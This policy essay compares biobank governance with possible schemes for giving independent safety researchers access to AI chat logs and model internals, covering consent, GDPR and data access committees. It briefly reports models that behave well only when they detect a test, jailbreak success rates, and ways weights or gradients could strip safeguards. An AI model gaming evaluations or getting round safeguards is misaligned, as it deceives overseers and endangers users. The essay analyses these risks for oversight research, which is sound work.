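# Biobank-Style Governance for Safety Researchers' Access to AI Usage Data and Model Internals

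## What safety researchers cannot see, and how biobanks share sensitive data

Companies that run large AI systems hold two kinds of material that independent safety researchers need and mostly cannot get. Deployment logs are records of real use: the prompts people type, the replies, the commands a system sends to other software, and details such as time and account. Model internals are chiefly the learned numbers (weights) that make up a model and the values it computes from them while processing a particular input. Leaked logs harm the people who use the system, while leaked internals harm the company that built it and, if the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, the public. Medicine has long had a similar problem with health records. Biobanks, which store biological samples and health data for many future studies, let thousands of outside scientists work on this intimate material under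 common rules. Advocates of better access to AI data have begun to cite them as an example to follow.

### Questions that outsiders cannot settle

An external researcher is a scientist outside the company who pursues their own question and means to publish the answer. Such a person might reasonably ask:

- How often does an assistant make someone's crisis worse over weeks or months of use?
- Does a model behave in ordinary use the way it behaves in safety tests?
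- Does a model ever conceal something that it represents internally?

Companies publish some usage statistics and summaries on crises, but these help little because any harm builds up across many sessions. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, made this point in August 2026 using the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. According to the court filings, he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months, and the chatbot mentioned suicide six times more often than he did. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so it is not neutral, and a single case cannot show how common such harm is. Still, even these details became public only through a lawsuit.

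Researchers who want more than one case can recruit their own participants. For *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion chatbots, a university team collected chat logs, interviews and repeated mood surveys from users. This is slow and expensive, and it reaches few people.

Comparing tests with ordinary use takes a large sample of real conversations with current models. The best-known public collection is WildChat. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) recounts that WildChat's creators offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 through their own web page to people who agreed to share their conversations. They used the data to find, for instance, that publicly available jailbreak prompts (texts written to get round a model's refusals) worked 70% of the time. But many of the models in the collection are now obsolete. The Center also complains that nobody can be sure where the conversations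 came from. Nicholas's account makes the collection method clear enough, but nobody knows how closely people who wanted a free chatbot and were willing to share their conversations resemble other users.

Concealment is even harder to study from outside. A researcher with access to a model's intermediate values can train a small classifier on them, called a probe, to check whether the model represents a statement as false while its output presents the statement as true. A customer sees only the output. Anyone can run this experiment on a model whose weights are public, but the result may not carry over to the closed models that most people use. For those, outsiders depend largely on what the developer chooses to report.

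### Why simulated conversations are a weak substitute

Researchers who lack real conversations usually simulate them, often by having one AI system play the user while another responds. MIRROR-Eval, the benchmark in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), is a careful example. It tests companion chatbots through their public interfaces with simulated suicide-crisis conversations, using personas and prompts that mental health practitioners reviewed. It doesn't require the companies' help or expose any real person's data. Running the same experiment on people in crisis would be unethical, so for some purposes simulation would be the right method even if researchers had access to real conversations.

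A scripted test cannot measure how often something happens in real use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are. A scripted test can provide evidence about what happens if a user says certain things, but only records of use can show how many users say them. Nicholas illustrates why this matters for policy. In early 2024, researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, and soon afterwards Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Outsiders could not tell whether this blocked more misinformation than useful answers, because they did not know how many people asked Gemini about elections or what they asked.

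Simulated conversations are useful only to the extent that the simulated user resembles real users. Checking this requires comparing them with a large body of real logs, but researchers use simulations because they don't have those logs.

Leading models can also increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use and adapt their behaviour to score better, which the Center calls "eval awareness". This undermines the comparison of tests with ordinary use most directly, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but they have to keep improving them as models improve. The Center argues that studying real logs avoids the problem entirely, because there is no test to detect. That seems right, but logs also leave out information that researchers need. Nicholas points out that a request for an email chasing an unpaid bill looks the same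 whether the user is a freelancer or a phishing scammer. Logs also don't show what the user did after the conversation, which is usually what a safety researcher wants to know.

### What logs and internals contain, and whom they could hurt

In Nicholas's inventory, a company's chat logs may contain the user's prompts and any uploaded files; the text, images or error messages the system returned; and what the user did next, such as asking for a new answer, flagging the reply or sharing it. The logs also include metadata, namely timestamps, session identifiers, the version of the system, refusals and policy violations. Other metadata concerns the user directly, including account identifiers, device and location. Nicholas left it out of his proposals because it makes re-identification (linking a record stripped of names to the person it came from) too easy. When the AI system acts as an agent,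 the log can also include whatever the agent opened on the user's behalf, such as an inbox or a company's files.

Users have the most to lose from disclosure. They ask chatbots about illness, use them as therapists, and have sexual conversations with them. They also write about other people's private lives, such as a sister's divorce or a colleague's drinking, and those people have no account with the company and don't know the record exists. Employees paste in source code and confidential business data, so any disclosure also affects their employers. The wider public is harmed too if fear of exposure drives people away from uses that would have helped them.

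Companies have their own reasons to worry. Logs may show that a product works less well than advertised, or that people use it for ugly purposes. They are also valuable to competitors, who can train their own models on a large set of another model's answers. Nicholas cites a Berkeley team that trained an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, at a cost of about $300, and puts the result at roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance. The team's measure was crude, because GPT-4 did the grading.

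Model internals come in layers:

- **Weights** are the model itself, in the sense that anyone who copies them can run it.
- **Activations** are the intermediate values that the model computes for one input.
- **Gradients** describe how a change in each weight, or in the input, would change the output.
- **Token probabilities** show which words the model nearly produced.
- **Raw reasoning text** is the working that some models write before they answer, which companies often hide or summarise.

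Each kind of access carries a different risk. Someone who steals the weights has the product and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Gradients make it easier to search for inputs that defeat those safeguards. Reasoning text helps competitors imitate the model, as chat logs do. Internals can also raise privacy concerns, because activations recorded while a model reads someone's conversation carry information about that conversation.

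### Proposals to borrow from other fields

In *Grounding AI Policy*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington, Nicholas described a "use case information gap" in which outsiders could probe AI products for flaws but had no information on how people used them. At the time, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. He proposed three ways to close the gap. Users could donate their chats, companies could report on how people use the products in high-risk fields such as health, or researchers could get direct access to logs. To protect users under direct access, researchers could work in a secure, monitored environment, or companies could run queries on their behalf or add random noise to the data to mask individuals. He said nobody knew whether any of these protections would be good enough, and he recommended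 pilots. As precedents, he cited drug and device makers that give researchers clinical trial data under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and utilities that share electricity records.

Researchers' access has improved a little since then, most recently through a pilot at Anthropic in 2026. The Center for Humane Technology reports that some researchers now have partnerships with AI companies, but describes these as one-off, time-limited, and open mainly to people with contacts inside. It explicitly compares access to AI data with access to medical data, and gives three examples. UK Biobank lets approved researchers from anywhere study the health of half a million volunteers. The FDA's Sentinel System, which monitors drug safety, leaves records with the hospitals and insurers that hold them; researchers send queries and receive only answers. The European Genome-phenome Archive controls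 access to genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies, each with its own consent terms.

These designs differ considerably, and the Center prefers something closer to Sentinel than to UK Biobank. It would like AI companies to build a shared query framework so that researchers can compare usage across the industry. Because companies may never agree, it would collect donated chats in the meantime. But it also says researchers need actual transcripts, linked across sessions for each anonymised user, with some way to relate them to demographics, health scores or loneliness. Each of those links makes the data more informative and the person easier to identify. Both proposals concern usage data, so extending the biobank idea to model internals goes beyond what either organisation has asked for.

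### How a biobank works

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data and samples from about 500,000 people. It invited people aged 40 to 69 using only basic details from National Health Service records, such as name, address and date of birth. UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) explained that volunteers would spend two to three hours answering questions, being measured and giving samples of blood, saliva and urine, and would then let the charity follow their medical records for many years. It also said that they would receive some measurements on the day but none of their other results, and that the project was meant to benefit future generations.

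Nobody could tell these volunteers which studies scientists would run on their data ten or twenty years later. The volunteers therefore gave **broad consent**, which is agreement to a range of future research under stated governance rather than to one described study. UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006) covers "health-related research purposes", and the permission continues after a volunteer's incapacity or death. Volunteers could not accept some kinds of research and refuse others. They can withdraw at any time and may ask UK Biobank to destroy their samples and stop all further use of their data, but it cannot remove their data from analyses that researchers have already finished.

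A scientist who wants the data first registers, and staff check that the person is who they claim to be and is a genuine researcher. The application then describes the project, summarises it for lay readers and names everyone who will work on it. UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022) requires the work to be health-related research that is in the public interest and done by bona fide researchers. The same test applies to universities and companies, British or foreign. Reviewers do not question the science unless a proposal looks untenable, absurd or unethical.

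A **data access committee** decides which applicants may use a protected dataset, for what purpose and on what conditions. UK Biobank calls its version the Access Sub-Committee. Staff approve routine data applications and refer contentious or novel ones to the committee, along with any they think the charity should decline. Successful applicants pay a fee that covers costs and sign a contract promising, among other things, not to try to identify anyone.

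Researchers increasingly analyse sensitive records inside a **trusted research environment**, a controlled computing system that only approved researchers can use and only checked results can leave. This keeps copies of the data off university servers around the world. UK Biobank adopted this approach gradually. Its 2022 rules still let researchers download most of the data, and only the very large genetic sequence files had to stay on its cloud platform. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reported that a breach by researchers put participants' data up for sale in April 2026. UK Biobank has since promised, in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, that nothing will leave without passing through an "airlock".

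Researchers' duties continue after the analysis. UK Biobank's *Your responsibilities as a researcher* requires them to make all reasonable efforts to publish within six months of finishing the project, in a journal or on an open site, and to return the data underlying their findings within six months of publication so that later researchers can build on it. Those who fail to report or return results can lose access, and in the worst cases UK Biobank will tell their funders and publicise the failure. By UK Biobank's count, this arrangement includes more than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries and has produced more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers.

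### Where the comparison breaks down

A biobank exists to share data. UK Biobank claims no rights to inventions from the research unless someone uses them to restrict research or health care unreasonably, and no finding about diet and heart disease would harm it. An AI company, however, has a stake in the findings. The Center worries that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill will hesitate to publish unflattering results, and that the company may withhold data that points to serious problems. A case from social media gives this worry some support. In 2021 Facebook shut down a New York University project in which users donated records of the political advertisements they saw, citing privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission replied that the settlement did not require this and accused the company of using privacy as a pretext. Copying a biobank's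 application form would not solve this problem, because the company would still hold the data.

A biobank's most basic protection, storing identifying details separately, is also hard to apply to chats. UK Biobank can store names and addresses apart from blood pressure readings because they occupy separate fields. In a conversation, the identifying detail is often the subject, such as the user's employer or a custody hearing next week. The difference is one of degree, since a genome also reveals something about relatives who never signed a consent form. But a chat can name relatives and describe what they did, which a volunteer's biobank record does not do.

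Models pose a different problem because they are themselves worth stealing. UK Biobank gives all qualified researchers equal access, including commercial ones, and applying that principle to models would hand a company's main asset to its competitors. The closest parallel within the biobank is its store of blood and urine samples. Because samples run out, UK Biobank applies stricter rules to them than to data and sends every application to its committee. Model weights don't run out, but a company can permanently lose control of them through one careless copy. A scheme for sharing model internals could also match scrutiny to the material, but it would need much stricter limits on what can leave the premises.

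The most important difference is how people entered the dataset. UK Biobank's volunteers were adults who read a leaflet, had the chance to ask questions and signed a form solely for research. People who open a chatbot for help with homework or a rash, some of them children, have not enrolled in a study. Volunteers could also decline UK Biobank's terms without losing anything, while chatbot users who dislike the terms may have to give up the service.

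## Getting consent for research that has not been designed yet

UK Biobank asked each volunteer for one signature and has relied on it since. An AI company that opened its deployment logs to outside scientists would want a similar arrangement, because it could not practically ask hundreds of millions of users again for each new study. Bioethicists have argued since the 1990s over whether a single agreement like this counts as consent. Most of that debate also applies to chatbots, where the companies have a weaker case than the biobanks did.

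### Five ways to get permission

Medical researchers first developed informed consent for studies that did something to a person's body. The researcher explained one study and its risks, and the person agreed or refused. Biobanks made this model hard to apply, and there are now four alternatives to it.

| Model | What the person learns | What they can refuse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study-specific consent | The aims and risks of one study, before it starts | That study | Constant requests, which people ignore or accept unread |
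| Tiered consent | Categories of research, such as cancer or commercial research | Any category | Many studies fit no category neatly |
| Broad consent | The biobank's purpose, rules and oversight | The whole biobank, at the start or later | Some people's data goes into studies they would have refused |
| Dynamic consent | Whatever an online platform shows them, as research goes on | Studies or categories, with changes at any time | Upkeep of the platform, and the participant's attention |
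| Use without consent, under ethical or legal approval | Often nothing, sometimes a public notice | Nothing, or everything through an opt-out | Loss of trust if people find out later |

Study-specific consent gives people the most control in theory, but a biobank may supply dozens or even hundreds of new projects a year, as Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues point out in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (2019), and people tire of that many consent requests. Asking people to consent by category of research creates a different problem. A biobank that lets people refuse commercial research has to classify university studies with company partners, and much medical research now involves such partnerships. It can reject every borderline study and lose the research, or classify these studies itself and leave participants with less control than the consent form suggested.

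Letting people refuse consent also changes who is in the data. *The ethical aspects of exposome research*, a review of the ethics of research on environmental exposures, relays the concern that patients who agree to share their records differ from those who don't. In a safety study the effect could be large. People who use a chatbot for fraud would presumably not agree to share their chats at all. And if 1% of users discuss suicide with a chatbot, and 20% of them agree to share their chats, compared with 40% of everyone else, they would make up only about 0.5% of the sample, half the true rate, however large the sample.

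Research without consent avoids this bias and is common in medicine. American researchers may use health records without notice, consent or outside oversight once they have removed identifying details, as Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove explain in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (2025). The European Health Data Space, a new EU regulation on electronic health records, is stricter. Public bodies give researchers permits for up to ten years, which can be extended for ten more, and researchers must work in a secure environment. They don't have to ask patients for consent, but patients can opt out.

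### Can anyone consent to an unknown study?

In *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?*, Hansson, Dillner and colleagues (2006) recommended broad consent, which falls between consent to a single study and blanket consent with no limits on purpose. They set three conditions: biobanks must handle personal information safely, donors must be able to withdraw, and an ethics board must approve new studies. They feared that stricter rules would hold back valuable research. They also argued that if people want to give broad consent and the risk is low, a rule against it only restricts their autonomy.

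Hofmann, in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009), rejected nearly all of this. He thinks the autonomy argument confuses autonomy with liberty. People are free to sign anything, but a choice is autonomous only if they understand it, and nobody can fully understand a study that doesn't exist yet. He also finds Hansson and colleagues inconsistent. By their reasoning, blanket consent should respect autonomy even more, yet they oppose it because it might let others use up valuable samples for commercial or political ends. They therefore seem to rely on social benefit and to appeal to autonomy only when it supports the same conclusion.

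Hofmann finds the three conditions just as weak. Nobody can promise to handle information safely without knowing what it will reveal or who will want it. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh, investigators identified the killer using material from a biobank that existed to diagnose a hereditary disease. A right to withdraw does little for people who don't know they are in a study, or whose data has spread across many laboratories. Ethics boards also make mistakes. Hofmann cites a Norwegian board that approved a study of newborns that broke the country's rules on genetic testing.

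The objection about safe handling is too broad, because it would rule out all research on data that might leak, including research with study-specific consent. The objection about understanding is harder to answer. Mikkelsen and colleagues give the best reply, which is to ask what a participant needs to understand. Once the blood is in the freezer, the physical risk is over, and the remaining dangers are that the information may leak or that someone may use it for a purpose the participant objects to. Leaks depend mainly on how the biobank stores and shares data, which staff can explain at enrolment. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* similarly describes broad consent as consent to governance rather than to research.

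Mikkelsen and colleagues accept that this reply works for leaks but not for objectionable purposes. Tiers don't solve the problem either. In their example, a woman agrees to cancer research on the unspoken assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue. Cloning later becomes a standard technique in the field, and the biobank has no record of why she ticked the box. They propose a "deep" form of broad consent. Reviewers would check separately whether each study falls within what participants agreed to, with minority values in mind, and the biobank would keep telling participants what it is doing.

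A workshop at the US National Institutes of Health had already reached much the same position. It proposed broad consent at the start, oversight of later studies and, "when feasible", continuing information for donors (Grady, Eckstein and colleagues, *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples*, 2015). The qualifier "when feasible" weakens the proposal, because donors who hear nothing for ten years are unlikely to use their right to withdraw.

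Hofmann's position is closer to the defenders' than his title suggests. He would let people authorise future research they know little about, under conditions such as outside assessment and a right to withdraw. He objects to calling this consent, because the word suggests that the ethical questions are settled. The same caution applies when a company calls a setting consent.

Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, wanted to replace the single paper form with a digital interface that connects researchers and participants for as long as the research lasts. Mikkelsen and colleagues reply that the interface still has to ask for some kind of consent, and that asking about every study would bring back the fatigue and bias of study-specific consent. They also worry that someone who consents at home may have a relative looking over their shoulder. These objections have less force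 for a chatbot company, whose users already do everything on a screen without supervision. Such a company could easily show users what researchers are studying. Fatigue would still be a problem, so the company should tell users about research often but rarely ask them for consent.

Consent can also become outdated as a person's records change. Rothstein and colleagues imagine a healthy 25-year-old who lets researchers follow her medical records indefinitely, and whose records later come to include mental illness or domestic violence. They would limit access to future records to a fixed period, such as five years, before asking for consent again. Chat histories can change much faster than medical records. Someone who consents while getting help with an essay may be confiding in the same chatbot a few months later.

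### How people answer when asked

The eMERGE Network, a group of American healthcare systems, tested whether the consent model affects willingness to join a biobank. It surveyed patients of 11 systems about a hypothetical biobank and randomly assigned each patient one of three versions: tiered consent with controlled data sharing, broad consent with controlled sharing, or broad consent with open sharing. Of 82,328 eligible people, 13,000 completed the survey. After weighting to match the population, 66% were willing to join, and willingness did not differ between the versions. 86% would want to know what would happen if a researcher misused their data.

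De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, got a less comfortable result by letting people compare. They showed five policies to a nationally representative sample of 1,599 American adults. Their "blanket consent" included committee review of every project, so it was close to what others call broad consent. The respondents disliked both extremes:

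| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket consent | 44% | 38% |
| Blanket consent with a warning about moral concerns | 28% | 4% |
| Blanket consent with project information and easy withdrawal | 29% | 6% |
| Blanket consent with a list of uses to exclude | 35% | 7% |
| Separate consent for every study | 43% | 45% |

The results of the two surveys are compatible. Each eMERGE patient judged whether a single offer was good enough, while respondents to the survey by De Vries and colleagues could see the alternatives. About a third of the people who would have donated under blanket consent still called it unacceptable as a policy, so high enrolment is weak evidence that participants approve of the terms. Both surveys also asked about hypothetical biobanks, and only 16% of eligible patients answered the eMERGE survey. People who ignore surveys may also be less willing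 to share data.

Willingness to consent depended a good deal on the purpose of the research. Figures from De Vries and colleagues imply that about 32% of respondents were unwilling to give blanket consent at the outset. This rose to about 44% when they read that their donation might help companies earn profits, and to half when they read that it might lead to better abortion methods.

Many people also want researchers to ask before taking anything. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* describes a telephone survey of 751 people near the University of Iowa about storing leftover clinical samples. In the survey, 67% preferred opt-in consent, 18% preferred opt-out consent, and 5% preferred no consent at all. The respondents were mostly white, female and well off, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but a large majority wanted to opt in even for samples that would otherwise be thrown away.

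### Two agreements that went wrong

In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a very high rate of diabetes. The donors believed they were helping diabetes research, although the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university's governing board settled the legal claims, paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining blood.

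A national survey would not have given much warning. When De Vries and colleagues told respondents that research on the origins of ethnic groups might conflict with some people's beliefs, the share unwilling to donate rose by only about four percentage points. A use that hardly troubles the majority can seriously wrong the people it concerns, so reviewers checking scope have to consider minority values.

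The dispute over insurers at UK Biobank was about whether its pledge not to share data with them covered all data or only identifiable data. Das, in *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*, an Observer investigation, found that UK Biobank had opened its database several times between 2020 and 2023 to insurance consultancies and technology firms working on tools to help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease. Das reported that UK Biobank had pledged not to share data with insurance companies. According to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge*, its chief executive, Rory Collins, called the article "extremely misleading" because volunteers had agreed to let approved researchers use de-identified data. Camrose (2023), in *UK Biobank*, a government answer to a parliamentary question, took the same position,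 stating that the assurance covered identifiable data and still applied.

UK Biobank seems to have the better case on the wording, but a volunteer who hears that insurers won't get their data is unlikely to infer that firms working for insurers may have it once the names are removed. UK Biobank has apparently moved some way towards this view, since it now writes that it "used to treat" applicants from insurance companies like other researchers. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* also reports that in 2024 a group promoting racist pseudoscience claimed to have obtained the data, and cites academics who think the consent documents left participants uninformed about such risks.

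### What chatbot users have agreed to

ChatGPT users had a similar surprise in September 2026, when *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The work was partly for safety, as the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. They could not see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that reviewers can also see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which sometimes hints at where the person lives.

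Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, argues that OpenAI's help article on model training provides a basis for the practice, that nobody hacked anything, and that human rating is a standard part of building these models. That may all be true, but a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. This is one worker's impression, though the public reaction would make little sense if most users had known.

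Other companies disclose human review in different ways. Google displays a line in Gemini saying that people review some saved chats, while Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews the chats of users who switch a setting on, after removing account identifiers, as Constantin reports. These notices all concern work on the company's own products. A user who leaves a training setting on, even deliberately, has agreed to a different purpose and different readers than an outside study would involve. When some defenders of broad consent argued that samples given for cancer research could serve other research because the donors had never refused it, Hofmann asked whether someone who agrees to give £900 to cancer research has also agreed to give £9,000.

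Accepting the terms of service is still weaker consent, because users who refuse lose access to the product. Neither act comes with the oversight, ongoing information or limits on the purpose of research that even defenders of broad consent require.

Anthropic's interview studies come closer. Users choose to answer questions from an AI interviewer, under a separate privacy policy that allows Anthropic to share responses with selected third parties, "such as external researchers or journalists". In its guidance for participants, Anthropic adds that this sharing will follow the choices they make during the session, and that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. But the policy also covers model training, and neither document describes an independent committee or limits what the outsiders may study. The arrangement also doesn't give outside researchers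 access to participants' ordinary conversations.

*Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 2026) provides some evidence on what users would accept. The researchers showed 157 American adults 12 descriptions each of studies in which they would talk to a chatbot, varying the topic, anonymisation, storage time, later access and other terms. Participants were willing to join in 61% of cases. Anonymisation and explicit consent made them more willing, while longer storage and wider access made them less so. Use of the data for training or personalisation also raised willingness, which the researchers had not expected. Nearly half of the participants were unfamiliar with the privacy policies of AI systems. The 61% is probably too high for a scheme based on deployment logs, because the participants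 came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and a new conversation about films or medical advice is much less to share than two years of existing chats.

### What European law permits

A company can have a legal ground for sharing data without anyone's consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers six general grounds, including consent and the company's "legitimate interests". Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must give it through a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so a default setting that a user never touched isn't consent.

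Recital 33, a passage that guides interpretation of the GDPR, lets people give broad consent to areas of research, because scientists often cannot specify every purpose when they collect data. The European Data Protection Board, which works to keep application of the GDPR consistent, reads this narrowly. In guidance that Rothstein and colleagues quote, it rules out broad consent for "any kind of—unspecified—future research purposes" with health data, but accepts it for projects within a defined scope and with extra safeguards. By that standard, consent to "research on how chatbots respond to users in a mental health crisis" has a much better chance of being accepted than consent to "research on AI safety", which is probably too vague.

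The GDPR also gives research some privileges that don't depend on consent. It generally treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, if the research meets Article 89. That article requires safeguards, above all using no more personal data than necessary, such as by replacing names with codes. It also allows national law to relax some individual rights where those rights would seriously impair the research.

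People discuss their health, sex lives, religion and politics with chatbots, and Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless a further condition applies, such as explicit consent or a research provision in EU or national law. Anthropic lists "Scientific Research" among its legal bases for using interview data. This is not one of the GDPR's six general grounds, so a company relying on it would need to show which law provides for the research.

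The other obstacle is the duty to tell people who will receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had passed coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to a consultancy. The EU's Court of Justice held that the duty arises when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone, as Constantin explains in connection with Project Lily. The case fell under a regulation for EU bodies that parallels the GDPR, but the reasoning should carry over to companies. A company that plans to share coded chats with researchers would then have to say so before it collects them, which makes old logs harder to use than new ones.

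### People whom the user cannot speak for

Children are the hardest case, because they are among the users safety researchers most want to study. Under the GDPR, children aged 16 or over can consent to online services using their data, and national law can lower that age to 13. That rule was not written for a research archive of private conversations. Medical researchers usually ask a parent for permission and the child for agreement, but asking a parent could reveal that a teenager has been confiding in a chatbot about that parent. A scheme could exclude minors from its general consent and let researchers study them only with separate ethical approval, preferably using counts rather than transcripts. It should also ask them for consent again when they become adults.

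Nobody has asked the people mentioned in chats for consent, and contacting them would often expose the user. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else, but it makes an exception for research where this would take disproportionate effort. The people mentioned have to be protected instead by removing details about them and by setting rules on what researchers may do.

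Sharing logs from business accounts would require the employer's agreement and a separate choice by the employee, because employees have no right to give away company secrets and employers should not be able to share what employees typed about their private lives. Anthropic does not currently offer its interviews on Claude for Work or to customers who connect to its models through their own software. A log-sharing scheme could exclude business accounts just as simply, but researchers would then see little of how AI agents behave at work.

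Withdrawal has limits even for a user who gave valid consent. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which covers biobanks and health databases, applies the right of withdrawal to future use of data, and withdrawal under the GDPR does not make earlier processing unlawful. Hofmann notes that researchers also need to keep data for a time so that others can check their results. Deleting one person's chats is harder still, because someone must keep a key that links them to the account. Destroying the key protects privacy but makes withdrawal impossible. No one can take back a distinctive sentence once a journal has printed it, so permission to quote should be a separate question.

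### What a defensible notice would contain

The notice should appear on its own, away from the terms of service, and users should be able to refuse without losing any part of the product. It should cover at least the following:

- People outside the company may read the conversations. The notice should put this in the opening lines and name the kinds of organisation that can apply, including any commercial ones.
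- The areas of research need enough detail for a user to object to one of them, along with the uses that the scheme forbids. Model training needs its own switch.
- Users should learn which records the scheme includes, such as old chats, uploaded files and memory summaries, and that removing names will not always hide who they are.
- An independent committee should check each study against the notice, and the notice should say who appoints it.
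- Permission should expire after a stated period. Until then, users should have a page that lists current studies and any misuse of the data, with a button to withdraw.
- The notice should give the point after which withdrawal no longer affects a study, and explain what happens to results already in print.

Such a notice would not help with research on fraud or other deliberate misuse, since the people responsible would decline to take part. Those studies need a legal basis other than consent and stricter approval, and the company should tell users that these studies take place.

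A company can also check whether people understand the notice before it relies on their answers. De Vries and colleagues gave respondents six true-or-false questions about the biobank and blanket consent. A similar quiz for chatbot users could start with a question about whether a stranger might read their conversations.

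## Reviewing applications for access

Users who give broad consent don't review individual studies. A data access committee decides for them whether each proposal falls within what they agreed to and whether the applicants are fit to handle their conversations. Biobanks have made thousands of these decisions, and an AI scheme could copy much of their procedure, but its committee would have to decide faster and examine more closely how much data each study needs.

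### An application to UK Biobank

UK Biobank closed its research platform in April 2026 after the breach. Researchers whose proposals were under review have to apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026). UK Biobank is restoring existing projects first and aims to take new applications again in late 2026. It will also check the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions more strictly, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The steps below are the ones it used before the closure.

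A researcher registers for free with an institutional email address and supplies a CV and a list of peer-reviewed papers. Staff aim to check these details within ten working days. The institution also needs approval. In its report on the breach inquiry, UK Biobank (2026) explains that an institution must have a record of legitimate health research and operate from a country not under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff use software to check both the researcher and the institution for sanctions.

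The lead researcher then fills in a short form with a title, a lay summary of up to 4,000 characters, keywords and conflicts of interest, according to UK Biobank's guidance for applicants. Applicants confirm that the work is health-related and in the public interest, and state whether anyone might consider the output contentious. They also choose one of three data tiers. UK Biobank charges £3,000 for three years of access to questionnaires, measurements and linked health records, and £9,000 for access that also includes scans and whole genomes. Students and researchers in lower-income countries pay £500.

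Staff epidemiologists can approve a routine application or send it back for changes, but only the Access Sub-Committee can refuse one. This is a good rule for any scheme because it stops staff from quietly turning down awkward projects. Refused applicants receive reasons and have three months to ask for reconsideration, but this is a weak form of appeal because the request normally goes back to the same committee.

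Approval lapses after 90 days unless the institution pays and signs the contract, whose terms UK Biobank does not negotiate. The contract binds the institution and places no direct liability on the lead researcher. Access lasts three years, and researchers can extend it by one to three years at a time for a further fee. They must send UK Biobank a copy of any paper two weeks before publication, with a warning if it is likely to cause controversy, but they don't need permission to publish.

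Every institution also files a yearly report. Staff compare the resulting papers with the approved project, and the papers' authors with the people named on the application. They ask for an explanation if either doesn't match.

### A separate committee for each dataset

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds genetic and health data from many studies in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). Volunteers in different studies signed different consent forms, so NIH can't judge all applications by the same test. An addendum for each dataset sets out the limits on its use and names the committee responsible for the dataset, under both NIH's *Data Use Certification Agreement* (2023) and the terms NIH has applied since January 2025.

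A researcher who wants to combine datasets may therefore have to apply to several committees, and an official at the researcher's institution has to approve each request. Slides from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2020) describe officials reviewing differently formatted requests and signing a different agreement for each committee. The slides propose a "library card" system, in which an official authorises a researcher once and the researcher can then apply to committees repeatedly.

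UK Biobank can use one committee because all its volunteers accepted the same terms. A single AI company could do the same. A scheme covering several companies would need several committees, as dbGaP does, unless the companies first agreed on a common notice to users.

### What committees judge

Access committees generally consider whether a study serves the public interest, fits the participants' consent and needs the data requested, and whether the applicants are competent and will keep the data secure. UK Biobank does relatively little to check need. Until 2016 it supplied specific datasets for a question stated in advance. It then began to allow exploratory projects, because genetic researchers often search the whole genome without a hypothesis. A project still needs definable limits, and UK Biobank warns that "an application to study anything about everything will not be successful".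 But applicants select a tier, and the form has no field for explaining why a cheaper one would not be enough.

The British privacy campaign group medConfidential (2026) complains that the form seems to have even fewer questions now than in 2024, and doubts that it meets UK Biobank's obligations to volunteers and to the doctors who supply records. Other data holders require more information from applicants. Clinical Study Data Request, which shares data from drug trials, asks for a proposal covering funding, statistical methods and publication plans, according to a survey of such schemes by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit.

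A light form is defensible at UK Biobank, whose volunteers agreed to wide use of everything they gave, but it would be much harder to defend for chat logs. Most safety questions need only a limited set of data, such as 5,000 conversations about medicines, which reveals far less than the complete chat histories of 5,000 people.

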